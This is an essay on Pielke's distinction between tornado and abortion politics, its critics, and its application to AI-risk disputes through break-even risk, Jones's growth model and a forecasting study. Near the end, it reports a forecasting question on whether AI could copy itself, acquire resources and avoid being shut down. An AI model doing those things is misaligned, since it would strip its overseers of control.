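# Pielke's tornado politics and abortion politics, applied to disputes over AI

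## What Pielke meant by tornado politics and abortion politics

Tornado politics and abortion politics are two kinds of collective decision that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. named in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about how scientists and other experts should deal with policymakers. In tornado politics, the people deciding want the same outcome and uncertainty is low or manageable, so information can settle what they should do. In abortion politics, their values conflict, and more information does not bring agreement. The book appeared long before the current disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), and its main cases are environmental policy, embryonic stem cells and the American decision to go to war in Iraq.

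Pielke had worked with both scientists and policymakers. As a student he worked among ozone researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, who used to say that the world would be better if policymakers understood their science. He then went to work for the science committee of the House of Representatives, where he heard people in Washington complain that scientists didn't understand politics, as he recalls in the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023). He taught for more than twenty years at the University of Colorado Boulder and has since joined the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, a move he discusses in *Pielke on the Fringe*. His research on the cost of weather disasters drew him into the climate disputes that supply many of his examples, so he writes about them as a participant as well as an analyst.

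### The auditorium

The fullest retelling of Pielke's thought experiment is in a 2008 American Scientist review by Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society who doubts that the line between the two kinds of politics is fixed. You are in an auditorium with fifty other people when somebody calls out that a tornado is approaching fast. The group has to decide whether to take refuge in the basement. Everyone wants to live, but they don't know where the tornado is, how soon it will arrive or how hard it will strike. Once they know this and believe it, they have very little left to argue about.

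In abortion politics, the same people in the same room must decide whether to permit abortion in their community. The question is still "What should we do?", but no report from outside the room could answer it. Facts remain relevant. In *Devaluing Science*, his review of the book in The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler mentions fetal development and the relative safety of different procedures as facts a voter might want to know. But two people can agree on all of these facts and still vote on opposite sides because they disagree about what is right.

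David Pannell of the University of Western Australia adapts the tornado case in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, making the choice a little harder. The group can shelter in a reasonably safe basement or go to a completely safe tornado shelter some distance away, but anyone the storm catches on the way will probably die. If the tornado is an hour away, the group should go to the shelter, and if it is five minutes away, they should go to the basement. A good forecast is therefore very useful, because it can reverse the decision without changing what anyone cares about.

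Pielke sets out the difference as a list of paired terms, which Pannell reproduces. In tornado politics people use information to evaluate their options, while in abortion politics they use it to rationalise a choice they have already made. People facing a tornado want comprehensive analysis, since a fact they overlook could kill them. People campaigning over abortion want selective analysis, since a fact that helps the other side is of no use to them. Later pairs contrast logic with narrative, and the search for enlightenment with the search for power. The last pair is technocracy and pluralism. Experts can more or less run decisions of the tornado kind, while those of the abortion kind are a matter for bargaining among groups that want different things.

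Some of the words used to describe abortion politics, such as "emotional", sound like reproaches, but Pielke doesn't rank either kind of politics above the other. People handle the issues differently because the issues differ. In a passage that Adler quotes, Pielke writes that settling conflicts through the political process is "much better than any of the alternatives".

### Two conditions

Pielke uses two conditions to distinguish tornado politics from abortion politics. In *Values*, the chapter that contains the thought experiment, Pielke (2007) writes that science plays one role where there is "values consensus and low uncertainty" and another in the opposite circumstances. Values consensus means that the people deciding agree on which outcomes they want. In an April 2007 column, reprinted in *Pielke's Perspective* (Pielke, 2015), he states the second condition more loosely, requiring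 that scientific uncertainty be "manageable (if not reducible)". The looser wording suits his tornado example better, because nobody can predict a tornado's exact path, but going to the basement takes little effort and makes sense for almost any path the storm might take.

Pielke uses "uncertainty" to mean that more than one outcome is consistent with what we expect, whether for the roll of a die or the number of whales in the ocean. Pielke (2007), in *Uncertainty*, adds that research often increases uncertainty, because studying a complex system more closely can reveal possibilities that nobody had considered. He also argues that reducing uncertainty need not produce political agreement. People who expect it to are confusing uncertainty about what will happen with uncertainty about what a divided public will decide.

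Tornado politics requires both shared values and uncontested science. According to Pielke's column, the role of experts changes if either is missing. He groups cases of values conflict with cases where "scientific certainty is contested", and remarks that these make up most political issues. His thought experiment doesn't cover people who share values but face contested science. Suppose everyone in the auditorium wants to live, but two competent forecasters disagree about whether the tornado is coming their way, and the walk to safety is itself dangerous. The available information doesn't settle what the group should do, even though everyone has the same goal. Pielke's advice to experts here is the same as for abortion politics, although better forecasting could one day end this dispute, unlike the one over abortion.

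Short summaries tend to leave out the second condition. Pannell ends by saying that science can help to resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values, and *Autism Scientists' Reflections on the Opportunities and Challenges of Public Engagement* reduces the argument to whether there is "significant value consensus". A reader who has only the short version will take any dispute among people with a common goal for tornado politics and expect evidence to settle it, which Pielke does not promise. He also does not claim that every real issue fits one of the two kinds. Taylor Dotson, who writes on science and democracy, notes in *Radiation Politics in a Pandemic* (The New Atlantis) that Pielke admits the contrast is rough.

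### The linear model

In much of the book, Pielke attacks the habit of treating every dispute as tornado politics. He traces the habit to what he calls the linear model, the belief that agreement on the facts must come before political agreement, and can compel it. The belief is so widespread that it can seem like good sense. Adam Frank, a scientist, came to the book while trying to work out what a science communicator should do. In Public Radio East's *Are Scientists Naive About Politics* (2013), he repeats one of its examples, a statement on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) website that research reduces uncertainty, so that understanding grows and assumptions change about how to address environmental problems. Frank's first reaction was that the statement sounded good.

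The belief is that factual agreement is both necessary and sufficient for political agreement. In *When Scientists Politicize Science*, Pielke (2006) gives a counterexample to each claim, both from the controversy over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book by the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg. Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than environmental groups claimed, and a number of well-known scientists attacked the book. Pielke reports that on forests, Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science but agreed on which policies made sense. On climate, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, was worthwhile or practical. These two cases, as Pielke describes them, are enough to refute a universal rule, but they don't show how often it fails. Adler reads Pielke's book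 as allowing that the linear model does hold in rare cases, where there are few options and people agree on underlying values. On this reading, Pielke objects to people relying on the model where those conditions are missing.

Pielke also thinks that relying on the linear model in abortion politics does damage, because it politicizes science instead of bringing it into policy. If the facts dictate the policy, whoever establishes the facts also decides the policy. Each side therefore has a motive to recruit its own experts, discredit the other side's, and judge findings by whom they help. Dotson (2022) writes in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* that the model turns the right to speak for the scientific consensus into "a political prize". Meanwhile, hardly anyone discusses the policies themselves.

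One of Pielke's examples is a 2003 paper in the journal *Climate Research*, which argued that the climate of the twentieth century was unexceptional over a thousand years. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol called it sound science and supporters called it junk. Pielke was more troubled that many scientists' verdicts on the paper's merits "correlated perfectly" with their public positions on the treaty, though he gives no count. Politics may have shaped those verdicts, but a scientist already persuaded by other evidence that the warming was unusual would also have had good reason to doubt the paper and back the treaty. The example still shows why an onlooker could no longer tell a scientific judgment from a political one, which may be enough for Pielke's argument about public trust.

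Pielke calls the resulting dispute "scientized", a word he borrows from the German sociologist Peter Weingart. In a scientized dispute, people argue about a conflict of values as if it were about facts. Adler's example is embryonic stem cells. Researchers who worked with them stressed the cures that might follow, and opponents stressed the promise of adult stem cells, which do not require the destruction of an embryo. Both sides made scientific arguments, but they were divided over the moral status of the embryo. In a July 2007 column, Pielke recommends that people stuck in such an argument ask "So what?" instead of "Is it true?" For example, whether greenhouse gases had made hurricanes stronger was then an open and bitterly disputed question, but Pielke thought the answer hardly mattered for protecting lives and property in the coming decades. Energy policy could do very little to change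 storms over that period, and the most effective measures, which were adaptations to storms, would make sense either way. His advice works when some action makes sense under both answers, but it is less useful when the right action depends on which answer is true.

Politicians also benefit from the linear model, because commissioning a large research programme to provide "answers" lets them put off a hard decision, perhaps until somebody else holds the office. Adler thinks Pielke overlooked another cause, which is that legislatures write the linear model into law. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health, even if regulation is impractical or another measure would do more good. This gives interest groups a strong reason to fight over the finding, because the statute leaves them nothing else to fight over. On this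 account, better conduct by scientists would not be enough, since the incentive would remain until legislators rewrote the law.

### The doctor and the feverish child

Speaking to Congress about climate change in March 2007, former vice president Al Gore said that if your baby has a fever, you go to the doctor, and if the doctor says you need to intervene, you don't reply that you read otherwise in a science fiction novel. In his column the next month, Pielke pointed out that the parents in this story are largely irrelevant because they accept the doctor's recommendation without question. Actual visits to the doctor can go several ways, and Pielke used them to explain the four roles that experts can take.

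| Role | What the expert does | The doctor and the child |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and does not deal with the people who decide | Publishes a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fevers, which parents may look up |
| Science arbiter | Answers decision makers' factual questions without recommending a policy | Answers a parent who asks about the risks and benefits of ibuprofen and acetaminophen |
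| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred option | Hands over a packet of medicine and says to give it to the child |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others | Explains the possible treatments, from waiting to various medicines, with the likely consequences of each |

The four roles are ideal types that real experts match only approximately, as Pielke (2012) says in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*. He doubts that the pure scientist exists outside the imagination. The name "honest broker" can mislead, because it seems to imply that experts in the other three roles are lying. Pielke usually compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists flights and their prices without recommending a destination.

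The fifth way to behave is the one Pielke condemns. Suppose the doctor seems only to be answering the parents' questions, but took $50,000 last year from a company that sells ibuprofen, or belongs to a religious organisation that promotes treating sick children without medicine. These influences are not misconduct in themselves, but Pielke writes that they can lead to stealth issue advocacy, which means narrowing the choice of policy while claiming only to report the science. He credits the phrase to Robert Lackey of the EPA. The parents believe they are hearing facts, so they do not ask what the doctor wants. If they find out later, they have reason to distrust the next doctor as well. Pielke worries most about this loss of authority.

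Pielke approves of advocacy when it is open. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) writes that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". In the interview with the Free Mind Podcast, his example of advocacy that isn't open is the claim that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change says we must halve emissions by 2030. The claim leaves out the condition that we must do so if we want a certain chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, a target governments chose through negotiation. The interviewer then described a scientist who states that condition, explains why they think missing the target would be bad, and calls for an end to oil. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". Both speakers may want the same policy, but only the second has told the audience which part of the argument is a value.

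Which roles fit depends on the two conditions. Where people broadly share values and uncertainty is manageable, Pielke recommends that experts act as science arbiters if they mean to guide a particular decision and as pure scientists if not. Where values conflict or the science is in dispute, he recommends that they act as issue advocates if they want to reduce the options and as honest brokers if they want to expand them. The column also describes one more arrangement, which is the closest its doctor's office example comes to a tornado. If the child is deathly ill and there is no time, the parents may ask the doctor to make all the decisions. None of the four roles quite covers this, since the doctor is no longer advising anybody.

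The pairing of roles with situations follows from the book's two-by-two grid, which Jasanoff describes. One axis is a view of science. The pure scientist and the arbiter hold to the linear model, while the advocate and the broker hold to a "stakeholder" model, in which policy-relevant science is never free of values and its users should have some influence on how it is done. The other axis is a view of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, politics is a contest of interest groups, and an expert may join one like anybody else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the alternatives so that others can choose among them. The arbiter and the broker fit Schattschneider's view. In tornado politics, then, an expert can act on the linear model without doing harm.

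Pielke wants all four roles filled, but he thinks there are too few honest brokers and that their absence does the most harm where the options are still poorly developed. In the 2006 essay, he wrote that it may not matter much if scientists take sides on abortion, because the options are clear and people's positions are already set. He contrasts this with the dispute over the ozone layer. While some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying it, others were inventing substitutes. The substitutes helped persuade industry to accept regulation, and Pielke suspects that the dispute would have lasted much longer if the inventors had spent their time debating instead.

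Pielke does not expect individuals to manage the broker's or arbiter's role alone when a dispute is heated, because hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy and everyone has biases. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later restatement for his newsletter, assigns both roles to committees, preferably ones with recognised authority and good connections to policymakers. Most people end up as advocates anyway, and he sees no shortage of advocacy in most highly political disputes. He worries that authoritative advisory bodies also drift into advocacy and may lose their legitimacy in public debate as a result.

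## Whether the two kinds of politics can be kept apart

Pielke's two conditions can each hold or fail, which makes four combinations, but he named only two. In tornado politics both hold. Pielke places abortion politics in "the opposite circumstances", which ought to mean that values conflict and the science is uncertain. Abortion is an odd example, since the medical facts are not what divides people. It makes more sense to use the name for any decision in which values conflict, whether or not the facts are clear. That leaves no name for decisions in which people share an aim but know very little.

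### The mixed cases

Nuclear waste disposal comes close to this unnamed kind. Almost everybody wants the waste to stay away from people. But Daniel Sarewitz points out in *Science and Environmental Policy* that before scientists could call an underground repository safe, they would have to predict how radioactive decay, climate, groundwater, volcanoes, movements of the earth's crust and human societies will interact over tens of thousands of years. Their uncertainty is hard to quantify, and it grows the further ahead they look. Sarewitz, a geologist who went to work for the US Congress, also doubts that research can resolve the uncertainty in time for a decision, because scientists who do their job well keep finding new questions.

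When uncertainty is deep, people who share an aim and have read the same studies can still disagree about values, because they have to decide how to act on what they don't know. Suppose one person wants to bury nuclear waste now, and another wants to keep it at the surface, where people can monitor it, until geologists know more. They may differ only in how far they trust the models, but they may also differ in how much risk they will accept and whose descendants they think should bear it.

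Britain's seat-belt law is an example of the reverse, where the main facts are clear but values conflict. John Adams (2016), in *Risk and Culture*, calls the evidence that a belt protects its wearer in a crash compelling, but it did not settle the argument in Parliament. Supporters of the law believed in imposing rules for people's own good, while opponents thought people should be free to take any risk that endangered nobody else. Compulsory vaccination raises a similar question. *From epistemology to policy*, an article on teaching philosophy to science students, argues that even an adviser who knew all the consequences would need a moral reason to suspend the right to refuse a medical intervention.

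The facts about seat belts are less clear once the question goes beyond the crash itself. The law took effect in January 1983 and raised the share of people wearing belts from about 36% to 95%, but Adams says that road deaths did not fall because belted drivers feel safer and drive less carefully. He reports a 25% jump in pedestrian and cyclist deaths relative to deaths among belted people in cars, although this ratio would also rise if belts saved people in cars and nothing changed for anyone outside them. On the law's 25th anniversary, official and charitable safety bodies claimed that it had saved 60,000 lives. Adams replied that this came to 2,400 a year, more than the number of car occupants who were dying annually before the law. If he is right about the drivers, the opponents' principle also gives pedestrians a reason to care how belts change driving, so a factual finding can matter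 a good deal even in a dispute about liberty.

### Two related schemes

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky classified problems by knowledge and agreement before Pielke did, in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, from which Adams took his chapter's title. In their grid, knowledge is either certain or uncertain, and consent is either complete or contested. They gave a remedy for every combination except uncertain knowledge with contested consent, where they put only a question mark.

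| Knowledge | Consent | Remedy in the 1982 grid | Example | Pielke's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Complete | Calculation | Sheltering from a well-forecast tornado | Tornado politics |
| Uncertain | Complete | Research | Storing nuclear waste | None |
| Certain | Contested | Discussion or coercion | Compulsory seat belts | Abortion politics |
| Uncertain | Contested | None offered | Moving cities away from a rising sea | Abortion politics |

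Consent is not quite the same as values consensus, because people can consent to a plan for different reasons. Douglas and Wildavsky also give reasons to doubt that the two halves of the grid are independent. Nobody can keep track of every danger, so people have to choose which ones to worry about, and the book is about how their culture guides that choice. Adams's examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which some people see as answers to shortages of energy and food and others see as dangers imposed by big business. People's values affect which risks they ask scientists to study.

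Post-normal science is a later, more ambitious scheme. Silvio Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, took the name from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. They rank problems by uncertainty and by "decision stakes", meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the parties have in an issue. Where both are low, standard techniques are enough, and they call this applied science. Next comes professional consultancy, the work of doctors and engineers, which depends on personal judgment, so two competent safety engineers may reach different conclusions about the hazards of the same installation. Where either uncertainty or stakes are high, the problem is post-normal. Funtowicz (2021) still describes such problems as the pair did in 1993, as ones where "facts are uncertain, values in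 dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

Like Pielke in his April 2007 column, Funtowicz and Ravetz think that trouble on either dimension is enough to change the role of science. However, their idea of decision stakes combines how much people could lose with whether they want different things. Pielke's thought experiment separates the two more cleanly, because the people in his auditorium could lose their lives and still have almost nothing to argue about. But his scheme lacks a middle category like their professional consultancy, where a lot of expert advice belongs.

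Funtowicz and Ravetz also want everyone with a stake in a post-normal problem, a group they call an extended peer community, to help judge the quality of the evidence. Their reason is partly scientific, since people living with a problem may know things that specialists don't. In one of their examples, Lyme disease, local residents were the first to notice a pattern in vague symptoms.

All of these schemes work better for particular questions than for whole topics. *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*, a book review, describes another fourfold classification, which the book illustrates entirely with the debate over nanotechnology. The book classes the effect of tiny particles on health as an uncertain problem, for which it recommends precaution and a role for stakeholders. It classes the consequences of nanotechnology for farming in developing countries as a complex problem,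 which calls for experts from outside the usual disciplines. Nanotechnology as a whole therefore doesn't belong to a single kind of politics.

### A line that moves

Sheila Jasanoff's main criticism, in her 2008 review in American Scientist, is that the line between the two kinds of politics keeps shifting as people learn more. Knowledge can come to constrain choices that once seemed to be purely about values. Her example is race. Biologists now say that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability or behaviour, and so it cannot justify discrimination. But people condemned racial discrimination on moral grounds without waiting for biologists, and most would still condemn it if the findings had been different, so the biology mainly removed an excuse for it.

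Carbon emissions are a better example. Burning fuel looked like a private matter until scientists connected it with harm to other people. Most people already believed that they should not harm others, so they could see the behaviour differently without changing their values. But people who accept the science still disagree about how much to cut and who should pay, so the dispute has moved only part of the way toward tornado politics.

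Jasanoff's third case is cell reprogramming, which makes adult cells behave like embryonic stem cells. She suggested that it might ease the dispute over stem cells by replacing a contested technique with a morally neutral one. Researchers would no longer need to destroy embryos, so nobody would have to change their mind about an embryo's moral status.

Pielke can accept that disputes move and still keep his distinction, as long as he says when a dispute belonged on each side. Disputes can also move in both directions. Funtowicz and Ravetz write of "yo-yo risks", such as dioxin, which experts have rated as more and then less serious. The objection is a bigger problem for his advice, because an expert who concludes that a dispute is abortion politics may give up on research that could have ended it. Pielke's enthusiasm for inventing new options partly answers this. Cell reprogramming is one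 such invention, and it would help by giving both sides something they could accept, not by proving one of them right.

### When experts narrow the options

Jasanoff also disputes Pielke's preference for experts who widen the range of options. She argues that in sharp conflicts over values, experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing it. In Britain, the 1984 Warnock report proposed allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, and banning it after that. Jasanoff says this limit was politically acceptable and served both science and the public.

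The limit was a compromise about values that drew partly on biology. Biologists can describe an embryo at 14 days but cannot establish that it is owed protection from then on. Pielke could reply that the commission added an option before it removed any, because a time limit lies between a ban and unrestricted experimentation. He could also call the commission an open issue advocate, a role he approves of. Neither reply answers Jasanoff's point that a paralysed society may need a recommendation more than it needs additional options.

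Much depends on who narrows the policy options. In a July 2005 column, Pielke criticised eleven national science academies for urging specific climate policies on the leaders of the G8 countries, and asked whom the academies were accountable to in doing so. A commission that a government has asked to recommend a law is in a stronger position. Jasanoff says expert bodies must pass democratic tests of balance and fair representation. She and Pielke are closer on this than on the Kyoto Protocol. Pielke thinks climate scientists embraced the treaty too eagerly and shut out alternatives, while Jasanoff thinks they could reasonably support it as a way to keep countries negotiating.

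### Values inside the facts

More fundamentally, values affect which facts people collect and how they collect them. Sarewitz doubts that geology would have had its plate tectonics revolution if Cold War governments had not paid for seafloor maps and a global network of seismic instruments. Funtowicz and Ravetz illustrate the effect on method with a toxic substance that regulators measure as an average. The average may be adequate for general purposes but still hide a dangerous peak or harm to an especially vulnerable group. If values affect the evidence in these ways, nobody can establish the facts first and then turn to the values.

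Pielke partly concedes that the two kinds of politics can't be kept apart. In his April 2007 column, he calls attempts to confine experts to facts and keep values out "highly problematic in practice", and he quotes Jasanoff in support. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, his newsletter restatement, he adds that answering factual questions is "never far from politics" on issues people care deeply about.

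Pielke's best defence starts from Sarewitz's remark that facts can be products of their society and still represent something real. The Cold War, for example, helps explain why people mapped the seafloor, but not its shape. Values can guide the choice of question without dictating the answer, though they sometimes influence the answer too. Pielke's July 2007 column mentions an American drug advisory committee whose members' views on a drug's safety could be predicted from whether the drug's makers had supported them. In the auditorium, the values behind the forecast cause no trouble because everyone wants the same measurements of the tornado. They do cause trouble when people want different things, but Pielke already treats those cases as abortion politics.

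This defence fails where the data hide a conflict of values. A town may agree that it wants clean air and accept an average pollution reading as proof that its air is clean. Parents of children with asthma might have asked for the peak readings instead. The decision would look like tornado politics only because nobody had noticed that the choice of measurement favoured some residents over others.

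### Agreement without shared values

People with different values may still accept the same minimum action. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, an article about biological research open to misuse, takes an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission picks a level of risk from reactor accidents so low that it assumes virtually everyone would accept it, and requires whatever measures will keep every citizen's risk below that level. The article suggests that regulators could do something similar for risky biology, where reviewers differ in their values as well as their knowledge.

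According to Jasanoff, Pielke himself claims that people can reach robust agreements over value conflicts without any new science. Agreement is difficult, though, because people who would all accept a very low risk may not all accept what is needed to achieve it, especially if they must give up research or electricity that some of them want badly. Regulators must also be able to estimate the risk, which is hardest in the deeply uncertain cases where a common minimum would be most welcome.

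Pielke's "So what?" argument, from the July 2007 column, is a way of looking for such agreement. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side. Whether the man goes around the squirrel depends on what "go around" means, and people who want to settle the question have to ask what practical difference the answer makes. Pielke argues that, similarly, before people ask whether genetically modified crops are risky, they should ask whether they mean a risk to health or to agricultural markets, and whether to judge it by precaution or by weighing costs and benefits.

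His main example is hurricane policy, which he thought did not have to wait for agreement about greenhouse gases. An earlier column helps to explain why. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel had published a study showing that hurricanes were becoming more intense, but he attributed all or almost all of the growth in American hurricane damage to people moving to the coast and building there. Asking "So what?" showed that people could support stricter building rules whether or not they accepted the study, though they might still have needed an answer about the storms to decide how fast to cut emissions.

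### Thoughtful partisans

Taylor Dotson proposes a different approach, taken from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought no expert had the time, information or value-free perspective to identify the correct policy for everyone. He therefore wanted experts to be "thoughtful partisans", who admit that their work serves particular interests and use it to help opposing groups solve a problem. Pielke's honest broker lays out options for officials to choose from, whereas a thoughtful partisan expects the options, and even people's interests, to change as the groups deal with one another. Lindblom called this process mutual adjustment.

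Dotson's main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Some firms had already begun to stop using the chemicals under public pressure, and the environmental group Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerator without them. In Dotson's account, the bans came largely after such efforts had lowered the political stakes and built a coalition. Greenpeace's engineers were partisans, but people outside Greenpeace could use the refrigerator they developed.

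Others explain the treaty differently. Sarewitz thinks that the science and the prevailing political interests happened to converge. In a September 2007 column, Pielke partly credits a regulation that the Carter administration proposed in its last days, which he says eventually led the United States to join the international negotiations. Government pressure and new products may both have been necessary, and a single treaty cannot show how much each contributed. But in none of these accounts did the scientific evidence alone compel agreement.

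The Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts applies the same approach to everyday regulation. Firms there pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute helps them find affordable substitutes. Its scientists can do this without first proving exactly how dangerous each chemical is or persuading the firms to care more about the environment. Dotson admits that mutual adjustment tends to bring gradual change, and calls the ozone treaty a rare case of rapid success. It also requires a solution both sides can accept, which engineers may be unable to provide when one group wants to forbid an activity and another wants to continue it.

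### A difference of degree

Pielke's distinction holds up best as a difference of degree. Pannell Discussions treats the tornado and abortion as extreme, stylised cases, with real disputes somewhere between them. One can place a dispute by estimating how much people would still disagree about what to do if they all accepted the same answer to the factual question. Very little disagreement would remain in the tornado case, and nearly all of it would remain in the abortion case. This estimate is a guess, and those in the dispute may guess in their own favour, since a side that expects the evidence to support it has a reason to call the whole matter factual.

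A dispute's position between tornado politics and abortion politics can also change over time, so any placement needs a date. Funtowicz and Ravetz describe how people argued over lead in petrol without conclusive environmental or epidemiological evidence, and eventually agreed that the danger to public health was unacceptable. An observer could reasonably have placed this dispute far from tornado politics early on, but would have had to move it closer later, even though some of the science was still unsettled.

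## Which AI disputes evidence could settle

The dispute over AI risk can look like tornado politics because nobody wants AI to kill everyone. If it is, the people building AI and the people trying to stop them are like people in an auditorium deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, and they need only a better forecast to agree. Pielke's distinction is applied to AI disputes here, and the classification is not his own view.

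The argument meets at most one of Pielke's two conditions. Tornado politics requires both shared values and manageable uncertainty, but informed people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe have ranged from about one in a thousand to one in five. People lose very little by sheltering from a tornado, but giving up advanced AI might mean losing medical cures and a great deal of wealth, so they have a reason to care how large the risk is before they give it up.

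Even the condition of shared values is only partly met. People who all want to survive still take risks to get other things they want, and they may disagree about how much risk to accept, for what benefit and for whom. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of small children would refuse.

### Break-even risk

We can calculate when these differences matter. Suppose a person is deciding whether to go ahead with a powerful AI system. Compared with not building it, they gain B if all goes well and lose L if it ends in catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Their expected gain is (1 − p) × B and their expected loss is p × L, so they should go ahead if p is below B/(B + L). This fraction is their break-even risk.

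Two people might both think the loss would be 10 times as large as the gain, which gives each a break-even risk of 1/11, or 9.1%. If one puts p at 1% and the other puts it at 20%, the first will want to go ahead and the second will want to stop. They disagree only about p, so measuring it would end their dispute. Both would go ahead if it turned out to be 3%, and both would stop if it was 15%.

Suppose one of them thinks the loss would be 3 times the gain, while the other counts all the people who would never be born and thinks it would be 1,000 times the gain. Their break-even risks are 25% and 0.1%. Even if they agreed that p is 5%, the first would go ahead and the second would refuse. Safety research that cut the risk in half would not settle their disagreement. Only evidence that p was above 25% or below 0.1% would do that.

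The gap between two people's break-even risks is therefore a rough measure of how far they are from tornado politics. But B and L depend on both values and facts, such as how much richer or healthier AI would make people.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses standard assumptions about how people value wealth and life to work out how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but also brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad for them as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from growth, so they should use the AI. A 2%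 risk is as bad as losing 12%, so they should never switch it on. Jones says these two risk figures are "completely made up", but they show how a small difference about the facts can reverse the decision.

If the risk is 1% a year, how long people should keep going depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the facts about AI are the same but the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, with what economists call a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have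 run a 4% risk.

In a fuller version of the model, people face the whole risk of extinction at once, when they adopt the AI. Jones counts welfare under extinction as zero. His cutoff, or break-even risk, is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare if AI goes well. This equals B/(B + L) when L is all the welfare people would have had without AI. The table gives the break-even risk for different levels of risk aversion.

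| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the risk worth taking, because the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. Medical progress matters far more. If AI also halved the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the break-even risk at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29% for people with a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for people with a risk aversion of 3. The two groups would then nearly agree. Research into what AI could do for medicine might therefore settle some disputes that research into its dangers could not.

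Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the break-even risk. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate, since future generations would also live longer. Hardly anyone who cares about future people would accept a 91% chance of extinction, so this result may reflect how the model is built more than what society should do. Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want a lower cutoff for extinction. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer.

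The break-even risk also varies from person to person. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people would for much higher living standards, so a policy that looks reckless in California might look sensible in a country where most people are poor.

### Forecasters who couldn't persuade each other

In spring 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about p. The Forecasting Research Institute published the outcome in March 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group consisted of AI experts, and the "skeptical" group was mainly superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Over eight weeks, they read each other's arguments and looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

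The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

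Most of their disagreement was about the longer run. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over that period, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics started from the assumptions that extraordinary claims about the future need a lot of evidence and that societies usually adapt to new technology, while the concerned started from the assumption that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

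These are disagreements about facts, but the evidence that would resolve them may arrive after people have had to decide. As with nuclear waste, people share an aim but know too little. A study of 22 people cannot show how the wider public would respond, and the estimates are now more than three years old. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament run by the institute found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred. That should make the sceptics less confident about how fast AI will progress, although faster progress is not in itself evidence of catastrophe.

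If we treat 0.12% and 20% as estimates of the risk of going ahead, the gap between them affects the decision only for people whose break-even risk lies between the two. Someone with a break-even risk of 9.1% needs to know which group is right. Someone at 25% would go ahead on either estimate, and someone at 0.1% would refuse on either.

### Cyberattacks and capability limits

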